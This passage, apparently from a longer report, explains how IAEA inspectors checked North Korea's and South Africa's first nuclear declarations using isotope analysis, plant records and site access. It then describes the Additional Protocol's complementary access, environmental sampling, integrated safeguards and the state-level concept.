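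The same methods worked well when inspections resumed. In March 2003, after about three months, the IAEA told the Security Council it had found no evidence of a revived weapons programme. Baute notes that the American-led search teams found nothing after the invasion that contradicted this.

### Poor design or unused authority?

Some specialists blame how the IAEA applied the rules more than the rules themselves. Trevor Findlay, a historian of safeguards, argues this in *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (Pursuit, 2022). When governments negotiated the standard agreement in the early 1970s, South Africa proposed limiting safeguards to declared material. Other governments rejected the proposal because a state could cheat by leaving material out of its declaration. Findlay argues that over the next two decades, inspectors gradually came to work as if this limit had been adopted.

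The agency had powers it could have tried, above all special inspections, which could extend to undeclared locations. But staff had come to regard requesting one as too politically sensitive. At the time, inspectors weren't allowed to use press reports in their assessments, although newspapers had reported Iraqi nuclear smuggling and Saddam Hussein had spoken publicly of his nuclear ambitions. Governments were also reluctant to share intelligence that might expose their sources.

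This argument is strongest for Tuwaitha. Inspectors knew that the site was much larger than the part they saw, so they could have named the place they wanted to visit, though Iraq might not have let them in.

Carlson and colleagues point out that the agency lacked information about specific locations on which to base a request. Sharing intelligence earlier may not have solved this. Before the first post-war inspection, information from governments pointed to a centrifuge programme, and the EMIS work came to light only afterwards. Some government may have known more than it passed on, but Thorne describes even the national sources as having little to offer.

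The IAEA left its wider powers unused partly because the safeguards system was poorly designed. The agency needed grounds for suspicion before it could use those powers, and its routine work gave it few ways to find any. A better-informed or bolder agency might have exposed the work at Tuwaitha, but finding Tarmiya or Rashdiya would probably have required a tip-off or a system that covered more than declared sites.

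### Programme 93+2

In February 1992 the Board of Governors reaffirmed that the IAEA could carry out a special inspection anywhere in a state with a comprehensive agreement if it had reason to believe that the state was hiding nuclear activities. In 1993 the agency started a wider review, called Programme 93+2 because it was due to finish two years later, in time for the treaty's review conference. North Korea's refusal of a special inspection in 1993 added to the pressure.

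The programme had two parts. Part I covered measures for which the IAEA already had legal authority: analysing all the safeguards-related information it could get about a state, obtaining plant designs earlier, taking environmental samples at declared sites and making unannounced inspections. This supports Findlay's argument, because the agency could have adopted these measures without a new treaty. Environmental sampling also made visits to declared buildings more useful, since particles from secret work can turn up on surfaces there even when the accounts are accurate.

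Part II covered measures for which governments thought new legal authority was necessary or preferable. These measures, mainly wider declarations and access, became the Additional Protocol in 1997. Baute believed that inspectors with such powers could have prevented most of the secret work in Tuwaitha's undeclared buildings.

The Board's 1995 position that inspectors must check declarations for completeness as well as correctness applied to existing agreements, so a state could not avoid this check by declining to sign anything new. In its safeguards report for 2005, which Carlson and colleagues quote, the IAEA acknowledged that its authority came from the comprehensive agreement itself, but that the tools available under that agreement were "limited".

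## North Korea and South Africa: testing two first declarations

In North Korea and South Africa, inspectors had to judge each state's initial report under the standard safeguards agreement alone, without the ceasefire terms that had backed them in Iraq. Both governments had run important plants for years without inspection, so checking the listed material was easier than finding out whether anything was missing from the list. To find missing material, the IAEA had to work out what those plants had produced.

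### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not take effect until April 1992. Its initial report, filed that May, listed a nearly finished reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site, as the "Radiochemical Laboratory". According to an account published by the United Nations, officials showed the IAEA less than 100 g of plutonium, little more than 1% of a significant quantity. They said they had separated it from a small nearby reactor's damaged fuel rods in a single operation, or campaign, in 1990.

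Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste, and took swipe samples inside the plant. North Korea had no obligation to allow the swipes. Former IAEA staff told PNNL, an American laboratory, that the North Koreans agreed because they didn't know how much the swipes could reveal.

A reactor makes plutonium-239 when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron. If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, and some of that becomes plutonium-241. The proportions of these isotopes depend on how long the operator ran the fuel and at what power. Reprocessing doesn't change them, because it is a chemical process and isotopes of the same element behave almost identically in chemical reactions. It never recovers all the plutonium, so traces end up in the waste. If the separated plutonium and the waste come from the same fuel, the plutonium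 in both should have the same isotope proportions, and those proportions should fit the declared history of the fuel.

In July 1992 the results began to conflict with North Korea's account. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel, and the plutonium, the waste and that history were inconsistent with one another. Hans Blix, the Director General, compared the plutonium and the waste to a pair of gloves that didn't match.

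Laboratories can also date a separation. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Americium is a different element, so reprocessing removes it from the plutonium and sends it into the waste. Freshly separated plutonium contains almost none, and from then on americium builds up at a known rate. Counting atoms of each,

years since separation ≈ 20.6 × ln(1 + americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241)

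where 20.6 is the half-life divided by the natural logarithm of 2. The formula ignores the decay of the americium itself, which is negligible over a few years.

Suppose a laboratory analyses samples in mid-1992. A ratio of about 0.10 would mean the plutonium was separated in mid-1990, two years earlier. A ratio of 0.05 would point to mid-1991, and 0.16 to mid-1989. If North Korea had run only one campaign, every sample of its plutonium should give roughly the same date. Clearly different dates would mean more than one separation.

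The method overestimates the plutonium's age if the plant's chemists leave some americium in the product. Blending also hides dates. A mixture with equal amounts of plutonium-241 from 1989 and 1991 would have a ratio of about 0.10, the same as the product of a single campaign in 1990. An operator can blend a finished product this way, but can't easily blend the specks left on different surfaces around a plant, which is one reason swipes are so useful.

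The IAEA's analyses pointed to several campaigns. An older experiment is unlikely to explain the result. In a 1993 statement to the IAEA, Blix said North Korean officials had told him they separated a few grams of plutonium between 1975 and 1977. By 1992, plutonium that old would have had an americium ratio above 1, about ten times that of plutonium from a 1990 campaign.

None of this showed how much plutonium was missing from the declaration, because plutonium from the same fuel has the same isotope ratios whether there are a few grams or several kilograms of it. de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt describe suspicions that North Korea removed part or all of the reactor's core during a shutdown of 70 to 100 days in 1989. If so, it could have had far more fuel to reprocess than a few damaged rods. The IAEA told North Korea that it could not rule out undeclared plutonium in "grams or kilograms".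 Its public report describes the mismatches only as differences in "characteristics" and omits the measurements, so outsiders have had to take the laboratory work largely on trust.

### Two waste sites and a refusal

Waste was the best remaining clue to the quantity, since processing more fuel leaves more waste. In September 1992 North Korea allowed brief visits to two places at Yongbyon that the IAEA suspected were connected to nuclear waste. One turned out to have no nuclear purpose. At the other, the visitors saw what looked like a one-storey building under military control. The IAEA later received information that the building also had an underground level, and asked to return and take samples there. It also asked to see another site, across the road from a waste store North Korea had already shown inspectors.

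North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the IAEA was using information from a third party, which it later identified as the United States. The IAEA replied that the agreement did not exempt a site merely because it was military, and that its doubts had begun with North Korea's own samples and statements. The IAEA had the better argument, at least about the source of the doubts, because North Korea had supplied the plutonium samples itself, even if American intelligence might have been wrong or even slanted.

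On 9 February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection of both sites, along with historical operating and waste disposal records. The IAEA had never before pressed for a special inspection against a state's wishes. Later that month its staff showed the Board of Governors a series of satellite images. Demetrius Perricos, who had led the first post-war inspection team in Iraq, described the images to PNNL. They showed a waste area that was later covered with earth and grass and planted with trees. Analysts recognised the type of site because they had seen a similar one in Iraq. The images couldn't show what was underground, but they made an innocent explanation much harder to believe.

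On 25 February the Board declared access to the sites and records "essential and urgent" and asked Blix to report back within a month. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, arguing that if it opened one military site, the United States would soon demand another. Blix answered that the safeguards agreement stayed in force during the treaty's three-month notice period. He also offered to discuss arrangements to ease North Korea's security concerns, as long as inspectors could still do their work, including taking samples. North Korea's minister for atomic energy replied on 30 March that special inspections were not open to discussion.

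On 1 April, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance with its agreement and found that the IAEA could not verify that no diversion had taken place. It reported both findings to the Security Council. Neither finding accused North Korea of having built a weapon, or even of having diverted a particular amount of plutonium.

The request for a special inspection failed to get inspectors into either site. But it turned a technical argument about isotopes into a question the Board could settle, namely whether North Korea would open two named places. The case reached the Security Council less than eight weeks after the request, though about nine months after the first mismatches appeared.

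North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, but it never resolved the discrepancy. The IAEA later reported that safeguards there had deteriorated further, with no inspections between September and December 1993. In 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor and agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production. It restarted the reactor in 2003 and reprocessed the fuel it had unloaded. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA reported in September 2022 that it had not had access to any location in the country since April 2009. The reactor's early history and the amount of plutonium North Korea separated before inspectors arrived are still uncertain.

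### South Africa's enriched uranium

South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991 and filed its initial report that October. Neville Whiting, who worked on the report, recalled in VCDNP's *Understanding South Africa's Past Nuclear Weapons Programme* that the work took seven people four years. The report listed hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. South Africa had no duty to explain what the uranium had been for, and it didn't do so.

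The uranium came from the Y plant, a pilot enrichment plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, which had begun operating in stages in late 1974 and closed in February 1990. A larger neighbour, the Z plant, made low-enriched fuel for power stations. Inspectors weighed and measured the declared uranium. But the IAEA's member states had also asked for a check on completeness, so a separate team of senior staff had to find out whether the Y plant had made more than South Africa declared. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) is an account of the work by three people involved in it.

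South Africa first offered the Y plant's operating records, but the team decided that these were not enough. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the team instead obtained accounting and operating records for both plants, data on the Y plant's electricity use since 1980, and the history of all uranium flows, including imports. The state-owned Atomic Energy Corporation had also prepared a long summary of past production, with yearly figures for material unaccounted for (MUF). The team checked the summary against the plants' records but left the MUF figures out of its evaluation because they were too uncertain.

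### The missing uranium-235

The team began with a balance of uranium-235. An enrichment plant doesn't create or destroy uranium-235. It divides the feed into a product with more of the isotope and a large stream of depleted uranium, called tails, with less. So

uranium-235 in product = uranium-235 in feed − uranium-235 in tails

For both plants, this calculation gave more uranium-235 in the product than South Africa had declared. At the Y plant, the difference could have meant that South Africa was hiding weapon material.

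The IAEA did not publish the size of the gap, but *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) gives an estimate. South Africa put the average uranium-235 content of the Y plant's tails at 0.456%, give or take 0.071%, and the plant had produced about 371 tonnes of them. An error of 0.071% in 371 tonnes is 263 kg of uranium-235. Doubling that to get the usual 95% margin gives 526 kg, or 21 significant quantities.

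South African officials said that this margin was more than five times the actual discrepancy, which puts the discrepancy below 105 kg. Cochran guessed that it was above 88 kg, because otherwise the officials would probably have said "six times". That is weak evidence for the lower figure. Still, a discrepancy of around 100 kg would be about four significant quantities, and Cochran estimated that it was enough for two bombs of the South African type.

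South Africa said the missing uranium-235 was in the tails. This was quite plausible, because the whole gap would disappear if the tails averaged about 0.48% uranium-235 instead of 0.456%, a change of only about a third of the stated error. The plant's managers had measured the tails badly because they regarded them as nearly worthless. About 600 cylinders held the material in layers, and its uranium-235 content had ranged from 0.2% to 0.6% over the years, so a sample from one layer was a poor guide to the rest. Cochran also pointed out that better measurements could just as easily widen the gap as close it.

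### Fifteen years of daily records

The team needed a way to estimate production that relied less on the tails, and found one in the Y plant's daily operating records. These showed which separation units were working, how much uranium went in, and what came out in the product and tails. From them the team could calculate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made and compare that with the declaration. Electricity use provided a further check, since a secret production campaign would also have used power.

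One inspector told PNNL that the team reconstructed the plant's 15 years of operation with hand calculators. They paid particular attention to periods when output had fluctuated and to shutdowns, when the plant was supposedly producing nothing. They also studied technical reports on problems peculiar to the plant, such as chemical losses in its unusual mixture of gases. The calculated capacity agreed with the declared production. Re-examining the records, especially those on uranium recovered after the plant closed, substantially reduced the gap in the uranium-235 balance.

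All this depended on the records being genuine. South Africa let the inspectors take samples of the original documents. The FBI and agencies in other countries tested the age of the samples, and the results agreed with the dates on the documents. The inspector who had studied the records most closely had never doubted them, because he had come to recognise the habits of the people who filled them in and didn't think anyone could fake those.

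His confidence seems reasonable. As with the tank readings at Rokkasho, a forger would have had to make thousands of daily entries agree with one another, with the electricity figures and with the uranium still in store. Genuine records can still omit something, and an auditor of AI developers' access logs will face the same problem.

The Z plant shows most clearly why the original records mattered. Von Baeckmann and colleagues report that for one period, the operating records showed much more uranium-235 going into the tails store than the accounting records did. The accountants had used inaccurate nominal values, while the operators had recorded values closer to the real transfers. Samples from the stored tails confirmed this, and correcting the accounts removed most of the plant's discrepancy. Inspectors who had seen only the accounts would have had an unexplained discrepancy and no sign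 of where the error lay.

### The bombs the inspectors had not seen

The team could visit any place it asked to see, but it learned little from visits alone. In 1992, acting on information it had received, it went to Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, and found a corrugated metal building with a large concrete ramp on the floor. Officials said the air force used the building for storage and as a workshop. The IAEA reported no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear explosives at the site.

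That was correct, strictly speaking. But South Africa had dug two shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s for underground nuclear tests, and a photograph in the 1995 article shows inspectors in front of a building that covered one of them. The team had also visited an abandoned building at Pelindaba that turned out to be connected to the weapons programme. According to von Baeckmann and colleagues, South African officials readily arranged these visits but claimed not to know exactly what had happened at the sites.

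On 24 March 1993, twelve days after North Korea announced its withdrawal, President F. W. de Klerk told Parliament that South Africa had built and dismantled a nuclear arsenal. It consisted of six finished bombs and an unfinished seventh. The government had reportedly feared that an earlier admission would bring confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. Perricos thought the IAEA would soon have had to raise the matter itself, because South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than it could have needed for its research reactor.

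The inspectors now had to check that all the uranium had come back from the weapons programme. They compared the records of the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had supplied the uranium, with those of Armscor, the state arms company that had made most of the bombs. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the highly enriched uranium had all returned and was under safeguards. Albright's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) differs slightly. Of about 478 kg sent to the programme, it reports that 385 kg ended up in the seven bomb cores, 88 kg became scrap that South Africa recycled, and about 6 kg, containing roughly a fifth of a significant quantity, was lost.

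Other parts of the history were harder to check. On 17 March, de Klerk had ordered his officials to destroy the programme's documents, and they had finished the day before his speech. Some records survived, including build logs for each bomb, and inspectors matched serial numbers in the logs to leftover components. But nobody had recorded how the first device was taken apart. Staff also had not recorded how much natural and depleted uranium the programme had used, because they had thought of it as ordinary metal.

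After the inspectors finished with the surviving weapon records, they recommended destroying those too, to keep the designs from spreading. Perricos remembered trucks carrying the papers into the desert, where his team and the South Africans burned them. That was probably the right decision, but it means nobody can repeat the inspectors' check.

### How the IAEA worded its conclusion

In 1992, with the discrepancies still unresolved, the IAEA said it had found "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete. A year later, it said it was "reasonable to conclude", given the normal uncertainties, that the Y plant's uranium-235 balance was consistent with its feed and that its possible output was consistent with the declaration. The IAEA had not yet resolved the Z plant's discrepancy, which it had given lower priority because the plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium.

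By 1995 von Baeckmann and colleagues could report a satisfactory balance for the Z plant too. They saw no reason to think that the initial inventory was incomplete or that any of the weapons programme survived, but said that some uncertainty remained, as it always does when a large nuclear programme first comes under safeguards. Albright notes that over the following years the IAEA and South Africa measured small amounts of highly enriched uranium in thousands of waste drums and slightly raised the declared total. The initial declaration had therefore been a little too low, apparently without any intent to deceive.

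### Samples, records, access and motive

| | North Korea | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Physical evidence | Samples contradicted the declared single campaign | Samples supported the declaration, but poorly measured tails left a wide margin |
| Original records | The state did not supply adequate documents | Inspectors studied about 15 years of plant records |
| Freedom to visit | Brief visits to two suspected sites, then refusal | Access to every place requested |
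| Reason to seek the IAEA's trust | It wanted relief from American nuclear threats, but not at the cost of opening military sites | It had given up its bombs and wanted other states to accept that |

In North Korea, the IAEA relied almost entirely on physical evidence to show that the declaration was wrong. A few swipe samples were enough, and they didn't depend on North Korea's honesty. They couldn't show how large the error was, so the IAEA also needed the records and the waste. North Korea made the mistake of allowing the swipes before it understood what they could reveal. A state that knew this might refuse them or clean the building more thoroughly.

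The original records were decisive in South Africa. Physical measurements confirmed the declared stock, but they could not have ruled out enough hidden uranium for several bombs, because the margin on past production was 526 kg. The daily records narrowed the question to one the team could answer, partly because the inspectors could check them against physical evidence, including the age of the documents and samples from the Z plant's tails. Kelley (2023), who took part in the disarmament inspections, considers the uranium check complicated but well within the ability of the IAEA's accountants. That seems fair, provided that the accountants have the plant's own records.

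Perricos drew a different lesson, telling PNNL that access was the most important thing. He had obtained a letter from South Africa promising it at any time and in any place. Without access, his team could not have taken its samples or followed up doubts about the records. But the team had stood in the building at Vastrap in 1992 without learning its purpose. Inspectors also need some idea of what they are looking for, and in South Africa that usually came from records, other governments or, eventually, de Klerk's announcement.

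Motive helps explain why South Africa handed over so much, but it is poor evidence that a declaration is true. Iraq also wanted inspectors to believe what it told them. North Korea made its own offer of access anywhere and at any time, then withdrew it when the IAEA tried to use it. South Africa kept quiet about its bombs for a year and a half while cooperating with inspectors, though its uranium declaration was substantially correct throughout. In both North Korea and South Africa, the IAEA learned more from what officials were willing to open than from their stated intentions.

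These two cases can't show how much records, access and explanations each mattered, because South Africa supplied all three and North Korea withheld all three. Neither case includes the combinations that would test the method hardest, such as a state that opens everything and still hides material, or an honest state that refuses access for military reasons. South Africa was also an unusually favourable case, since it had stopped making highly enriched uranium and closed the plant that made it.

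It was also lucky that the Atomic Energy Corporation had kept more than the required five years of records when the agreement took effect in 1991. With only five years of records, inspectors would have had none for nearly nine years of the Y plant's production of highly enriched uranium. For most of the period in which South Africa made its bomb material, they would have had little to rely on except 600 cylinders of badly measured tails.

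## The Additional Protocol

North Korea let inspectors take swipe samples that it could have refused, and South Africa gave them access because it had promised to in a letter. The Additional Protocol makes much of that voluntary help a legal duty for the states that adopt it. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the model text, INFCIRC/540, in May 1997. According to the IAEA, the protocol's principal aim is to provide assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities.

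The foreword to the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* requires the protocol of any state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement to contain every measure in the model. The version for 13 EU countries, published as the EU's *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1999), assigns some of the reporting to the European Atomic Energy Community.

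### Declarations beyond nuclear material

The standard agreement mostly requires states to report activities that involve nuclear material. A state could spend years developing centrifuges without telling the IAEA, as long as it put no uranium in them. Article 2 of the protocol requires states to declare much of what the standard agreement leaves out.

The state must describe research on the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds, authorises or controls, even if the work uses no nuclear material. It reports the scale of work at each place that makes certain sensitive items, such as centrifuge rotor tubes. It gives the location, status and capacity of its uranium mines, and lists each place holding more than 10 tonnes of uranium that isn't yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment. For every nuclear site it supplies a map and a general description of each building, including the contents if the building's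 use doesn't make them obvious. It also sends its approved plans for the next ten years of nuclear development.

To hide its programme under these rules, Iraq would have had to falsify or omit entries for its unreported uranium and many of the buildings at Tuwaitha.

The first declaration is due within 180 days, and updates are due by 15 May each year. A state with nothing new to report has to say so, which means it can't conceal a change just by staying silent. For private research on enrichment or reprocessing that the state neither funds nor controls, it only has to make "every reasonable effort" to inform the IAEA.

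### Why unchecked declarations still help

Inspectors will never visit most of what a state lists under Article 2, but the lists are still useful because other evidence can contradict each entry.

Countries must report exports of centrifuge parts every quarter, and the IAEA can ask the importing country to confirm a delivery. If the importer denies it, one of the two governments is wrong. If the importer confirms it but has declared no current or planned centrifuge work, the IAEA can ask what the parts are for. The IAEA can also compare declarations with satellite images. If a state describes a building as a warehouse but images show a new power line and cooling equipment, the state has to explain the discrepancy, whereas without the declaration the images would show only an unexplained building.

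The IAEA has more outside evidence than it had in 1991. The IAEA (2015) reports analysing more than 400 satellite images in 2014. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) adds that analysts use trade information, radar satellites and satellites that often pass over the same place.

This kind of checking works best for large buildings and traded equipment. It is much weaker for a small workshop that looks like any other, or for parts from a supplier who reports nothing. States can also answer vaguely when asked for a "general description", although the IAEA can ask them to expand on their answers.

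### Where inspectors may go

Articles 4 to 6 set the rules for complementary access, the short-notice visits that go beyond routine inspection. Inspectors have the strongest rights at nuclear sites and the weakest at places the state hasn't listed.

| Place | Grounds for a visit | What inspectors may do | If the state can't provide access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site | Making sure there is no undeclared material or activity | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals | No substitute allowed |
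| Mines, and places with raw uranium, exempted material or certain wastes | The same | Look around, count and sample material, read the records on it | No substitute allowed |
| Closed-down facilities | Confirming that they are decommissioned | The same as on a nuclear site | No substitute allowed |
| Declared research and manufacturing locations away from nuclear sites | A question or inconsistency in the declaration | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, read production and shipping records | The state must try to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
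| Any other location the IAEA names | A question or inconsistency in the declaration | Take environmental samples; look around and measure radiation only if the samples don't settle the question | The state must try to satisfy the IAEA at adjacent locations or by other means |

The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice of a visit, with its reasons. If inspectors are already at a site for an inspection or a design check, they can ask to see any other place there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The state may send escorts, as long as they don't delay the inspectors. Two hours leaves far less time to move heavy machinery than Iraq had in 1991, when guards held a team outside a military camp for three days while the equipment disappeared.

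If the visit concerns a question or inconsistency, the IAEA usually gives the state a chance to explain first. It can visit before doing so if waiting would defeat the purpose of the visit. It must still give the state that chance before drawing a conclusion, but the state can't block the conclusion by staying silent.

Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors can pick any building on a nuclear site to visit, without suspecting anything in particular. Before 1991, they would have needed a special inspection to see the rest of Tuwaitha.

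The protocol would have helped much less at Tarmiya, which Iraq called a transformer factory. Inspectors would still have needed a clue that led them there, and their first right at the site would have been to take samples. Iraq could also have said that it was unable to admit them and offered access to a nearby location instead. *IAEA set to win more investigative powers into Saudi Arabia's nuclear program*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes the protocol as allowing "snap inspections at undeclared locations", which is true only within these limits.

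Article 7 provides for managed access, which lets inspectors check a site without seeing protected secrets. A state can request it to keep weapons-related knowledge from spreading, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial information, and can name the sensitive places in advance. An enrichment plant might cover its centrifuges, for example, as Brazil has done at Resende. But the arrangements must not stop the IAEA from doing what is needed to provide credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there. The state and the IAEA have to agree on the details, and Article 7 has no rule for what happens if they can't.

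### What a swipe can reveal

Environmental sampling is the only method inspectors can use in every kind of place that complementary access covers, except in a few cases where a substitute is arranged. Inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths, seal the cloths in bags and send them for analysis. The IAEA has its own laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria and uses others in countries including the United States, Russia, China and Brazil. Using laboratories in several countries makes it harder for a state to dismiss a result as one government's fabrication.

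Handling uranium releases dust, and a single grain can be enough to analyse. A ball of uranium dioxide one thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about 6 trillionths of a gram but contains roughly 13 billion uranium atoms. If the uranium is natural, about 90 million of those are uranium-235. A mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass, can measure that proportion. More uranium-235 than the natural 0.7% means that someone has enriched the uranium, while less usually means that it is left over from enrichment. Uranium-236 is almost absent in nature and forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, so its presence points to uranium that has been in a reactor.

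In 2019 and 2020, inspectors used complementary access to visit three undeclared places in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at each. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023* (2023) describes the particles from one of them, reportedly a warehouse at Turquzabad. Some had the natural proportion of uranium-235 but had been chemically processed, which suggested that someone had converted uranium from one compound to another. Others were low-enriched and contained uranium-236, and some were slightly depleted.

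These results were strong evidence that nuclear material, or equipment contaminated with it, had been at Turquzabad. They didn't show how much material had been there or whether anyone had processed it there, since second-hand equipment can carry dust from wherever its previous owner used it. Iran suggested that a third party had contaminated the area as sabotage, but offered no evidence. The matter was still unresolved in late 2022, more than two years after the visits. Inspectors can find traces quickly with swipe samples, but they may need an unwilling state's help to explain them.

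Cleaning a site can also defeat the method. The IAEA decided that a fourth Iranian site, Lavisan-Shian, wasn't worth visiting because Iran had cleared it so thoroughly. Inspectors also can't yet sample whole regions. Article 9 allows wide-area sampling only after the Board has approved its use and the procedures for it.

### Rare visits, chosen by the inspector

Under Article 4, the IAEA "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" the new declarations. This wording keeps the protocol from becoming a second round of routine inspections covering every laboratory and mine. The same article allows visits to nuclear sites "on a selective basis", so the IAEA doesn't need a specific suspicion to visit them. It does need a question or an inconsistency to resolve before it can visit research and manufacturing locations elsewhere.

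The IAEA has used complementary access sparingly. It made 78 complementary access visits in 2014, compared with more than 2,700 inspections and design checks. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* lists 140 among 2,843 field verifications in 2017 and 183 among 3,011 in 2018. From July 2021 to June 2022, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace, the IAEA carried out 2,262 inspections, 676 design checks and 140 complementary accesses. Complementary accesses were therefore under 5% of the total, or about one for each state with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol.

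At that rate, choosing buildings at random would achieve little. In a country with 500 declared buildings, one random visit a year would have a 0.2% chance of landing on the one that mattered. The visits are useful because inspectors can choose buildings using everything else they know, including the contradictions that the wider declarations expose. The state can't tell which building they will pick, so it has to be ready to explain all of them.

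### Earning fewer inspections

In 1999 the IAEA first drew the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities. To draw this conclusion, the IAEA must find no sign that the state has diverted declared material or misused a declared plant, and no sign of undeclared material or activities. It must also complete enough verification work and deal with every anomaly, question and inconsistency it finds, according to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

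The IAEA has no fixed timetable for drawing the broader conclusion. Japan's protocol took effect at the end of 1999, and the IAEA first drew the conclusion there for 2003. Morocco's protocol took effect in 2011, and its first broader conclusion was for 2024. The number of states with the conclusion rose from 72 for 2021 to 75 for 2024.

The IAEA reconsiders the conclusion every year, and a state can lose it without doing anything wrong. For 2025, the agency was again unable to draw it for Ukraine. The European Union attributed this to conditions outside Ukraine's control, which kept inspectors from verifying some declared material.

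Once the IAEA has drawn the conclusion, it can move the state to integrated safeguards, which combine the measures in the agreement and the protocol to reduce routine inspections. By the end of 2021, 69 states were under this system. The reasoning is clearest for spent fuel. A state that diverts it still needs a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium. If the IAEA is confident that the state has no secret plant, detecting a diversion quickly is less urgent, so under integrated safeguards the agency has generally extended its detection goal for spent fuel from three months to a year.

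Choosing inspections at random saves more work. Suppose a state has ten similar reactors. Visiting each one every three months takes 40 inspections a year. If inspectors instead choose two at random each quarter, they make only eight visits a year, and the operator can't predict which reactors they will skip. A reactor with missing fuel still has a 59% chance of a visit within the year. The IAEA's older inspection rules counted a 50% chance of detection as "medium" and 90% as "high", so eight visits would reach the medium level if the inspectors noticed the loss when they arrived.

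Some plants combine random visits with "mailbox" declarations. The operator regularly submits a time-stamped electronic account of its operations, which it can't take back. Inspectors may then visit and check the account against what they find. Because the operator submits its account before it knows when they will come, it can't adjust its figures to suit the visit.

The IAEA must draw the broader conclusion about a state before granting any of these reductions, so a government can't sign the protocol just to escape inspections. But the conclusion rests partly on finding no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. If a state has a secret reprocessing plant that nobody has detected, the IAEA will have relaxed its checks on spent fuel that could supply the plant. Complementary access and the yearly review reduce that risk but can't eliminate it.

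### Is the protocol optional?

By the end of June 2025, 144 states had protocols in force, while 47 states with safeguards agreements did not. Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026.

Brazil and several other governments insist that the protocol is voluntary. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges them to accept only a comprehensive agreement. Brazil has also objected to taking on further duties while the nuclear-armed states are slow to disarm. The European Union calls the comprehensive agreement and the protocol together "the current verification standard" and considers the protocol indispensable.

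Brazil has the better case on the legal point. The IAEA uses the protocol's measures only in states that have brought one into force or agreed to apply it provisionally, as Iran did until 2021. But the European Union is right that inspectors can establish less without one. For 31 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in 2024, the IAEA concluded only that declared material had stayed in peaceful use. A state is free to refuse the protocol, but it can't then expect the same assurance about its programme as a state that accepted it.

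Saudi Arabia may end up somewhere in between. In July 2026 it agreed to a nuclear cooperation deal with the United States that would let it enrich uranium without adopting the protocol. The Arms Control Association, a non-proliferation group in Washington, criticized the deal. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said in September that inspectors would get "very, very similar" powers over conversion, enrichment and reprocessing, according to The Jerusalem Post, but he didn't give details. Strong powers at declared plants would help inspectors check that Saudi declarations were correct, but to check that they were complete, inspectors would also need access to places Saudi Arabia hadn't declared.

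### The state-level concept

Another dispute was over how the IAEA decides where to put its effort. Since the late 1980s it had followed the Safeguards Criteria, which set how often and how intensively it inspected each type of plant. From the early 1990s it also looked at each state's nuclear programme as a whole, an approach its staff started calling the state-level concept in 2004.

Under this approach, analysts map the technically plausible routes by which a state could get material for a bomb. In one example in the IAEA document, a state has a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. It could take uranium from the plant, make it into targets in a secret workshop, irradiate them in the declared reactor and separate the plutonium in secret. Iraq had done much the same on a tiny scale, with fuel it had made in secret. After mapping the routes, the IAEA sets an objective for detecting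 each step and chooses measures to meet it. A step may appear on several routes, so checking it well can cover all of them.

Russia led the objections, which peaked in 2012. Critics feared that the IAEA would replace rules that applied equally to everyone with political judgements about particular countries, perhaps based on intelligence from those countries' rivals. They also complained that IAEA staff had developed the idea without proper approval from governments. That September the General Conference, the yearly meeting of member states, asked for an explanation. The IAEA produced one in 2013, held six technical meetings in 2014 and then issued a much longer reply.

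The reply made several commitments. The concept would create no new rights or duties, and the IAEA would not use it to get protocol-style access to states without a protocol. The analysis of routes would consider what a state could do technically, without judging what it intended. Most information would still come from states and the agency's own inspections, and staff would check anything supplied by third parties. The IAEA also promised to consider only six factors about each state:

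- its type of agreement and the conclusion the IAEA had drawn
- its nuclear fuel cycle and technical capabilities
- the quality of its national accounting system
- the IAEA's ability to use particular measures there
- the state's cooperation with the IAEA
- the IAEA's past experience there

The list partly resolves the objection. A state's reactors are easy to count, but its "cooperation" is harder to measure, and two inspectors could reasonably disagree about it. The plan for each state is also an internal IAEA document, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the agency has treated similar countries alike.

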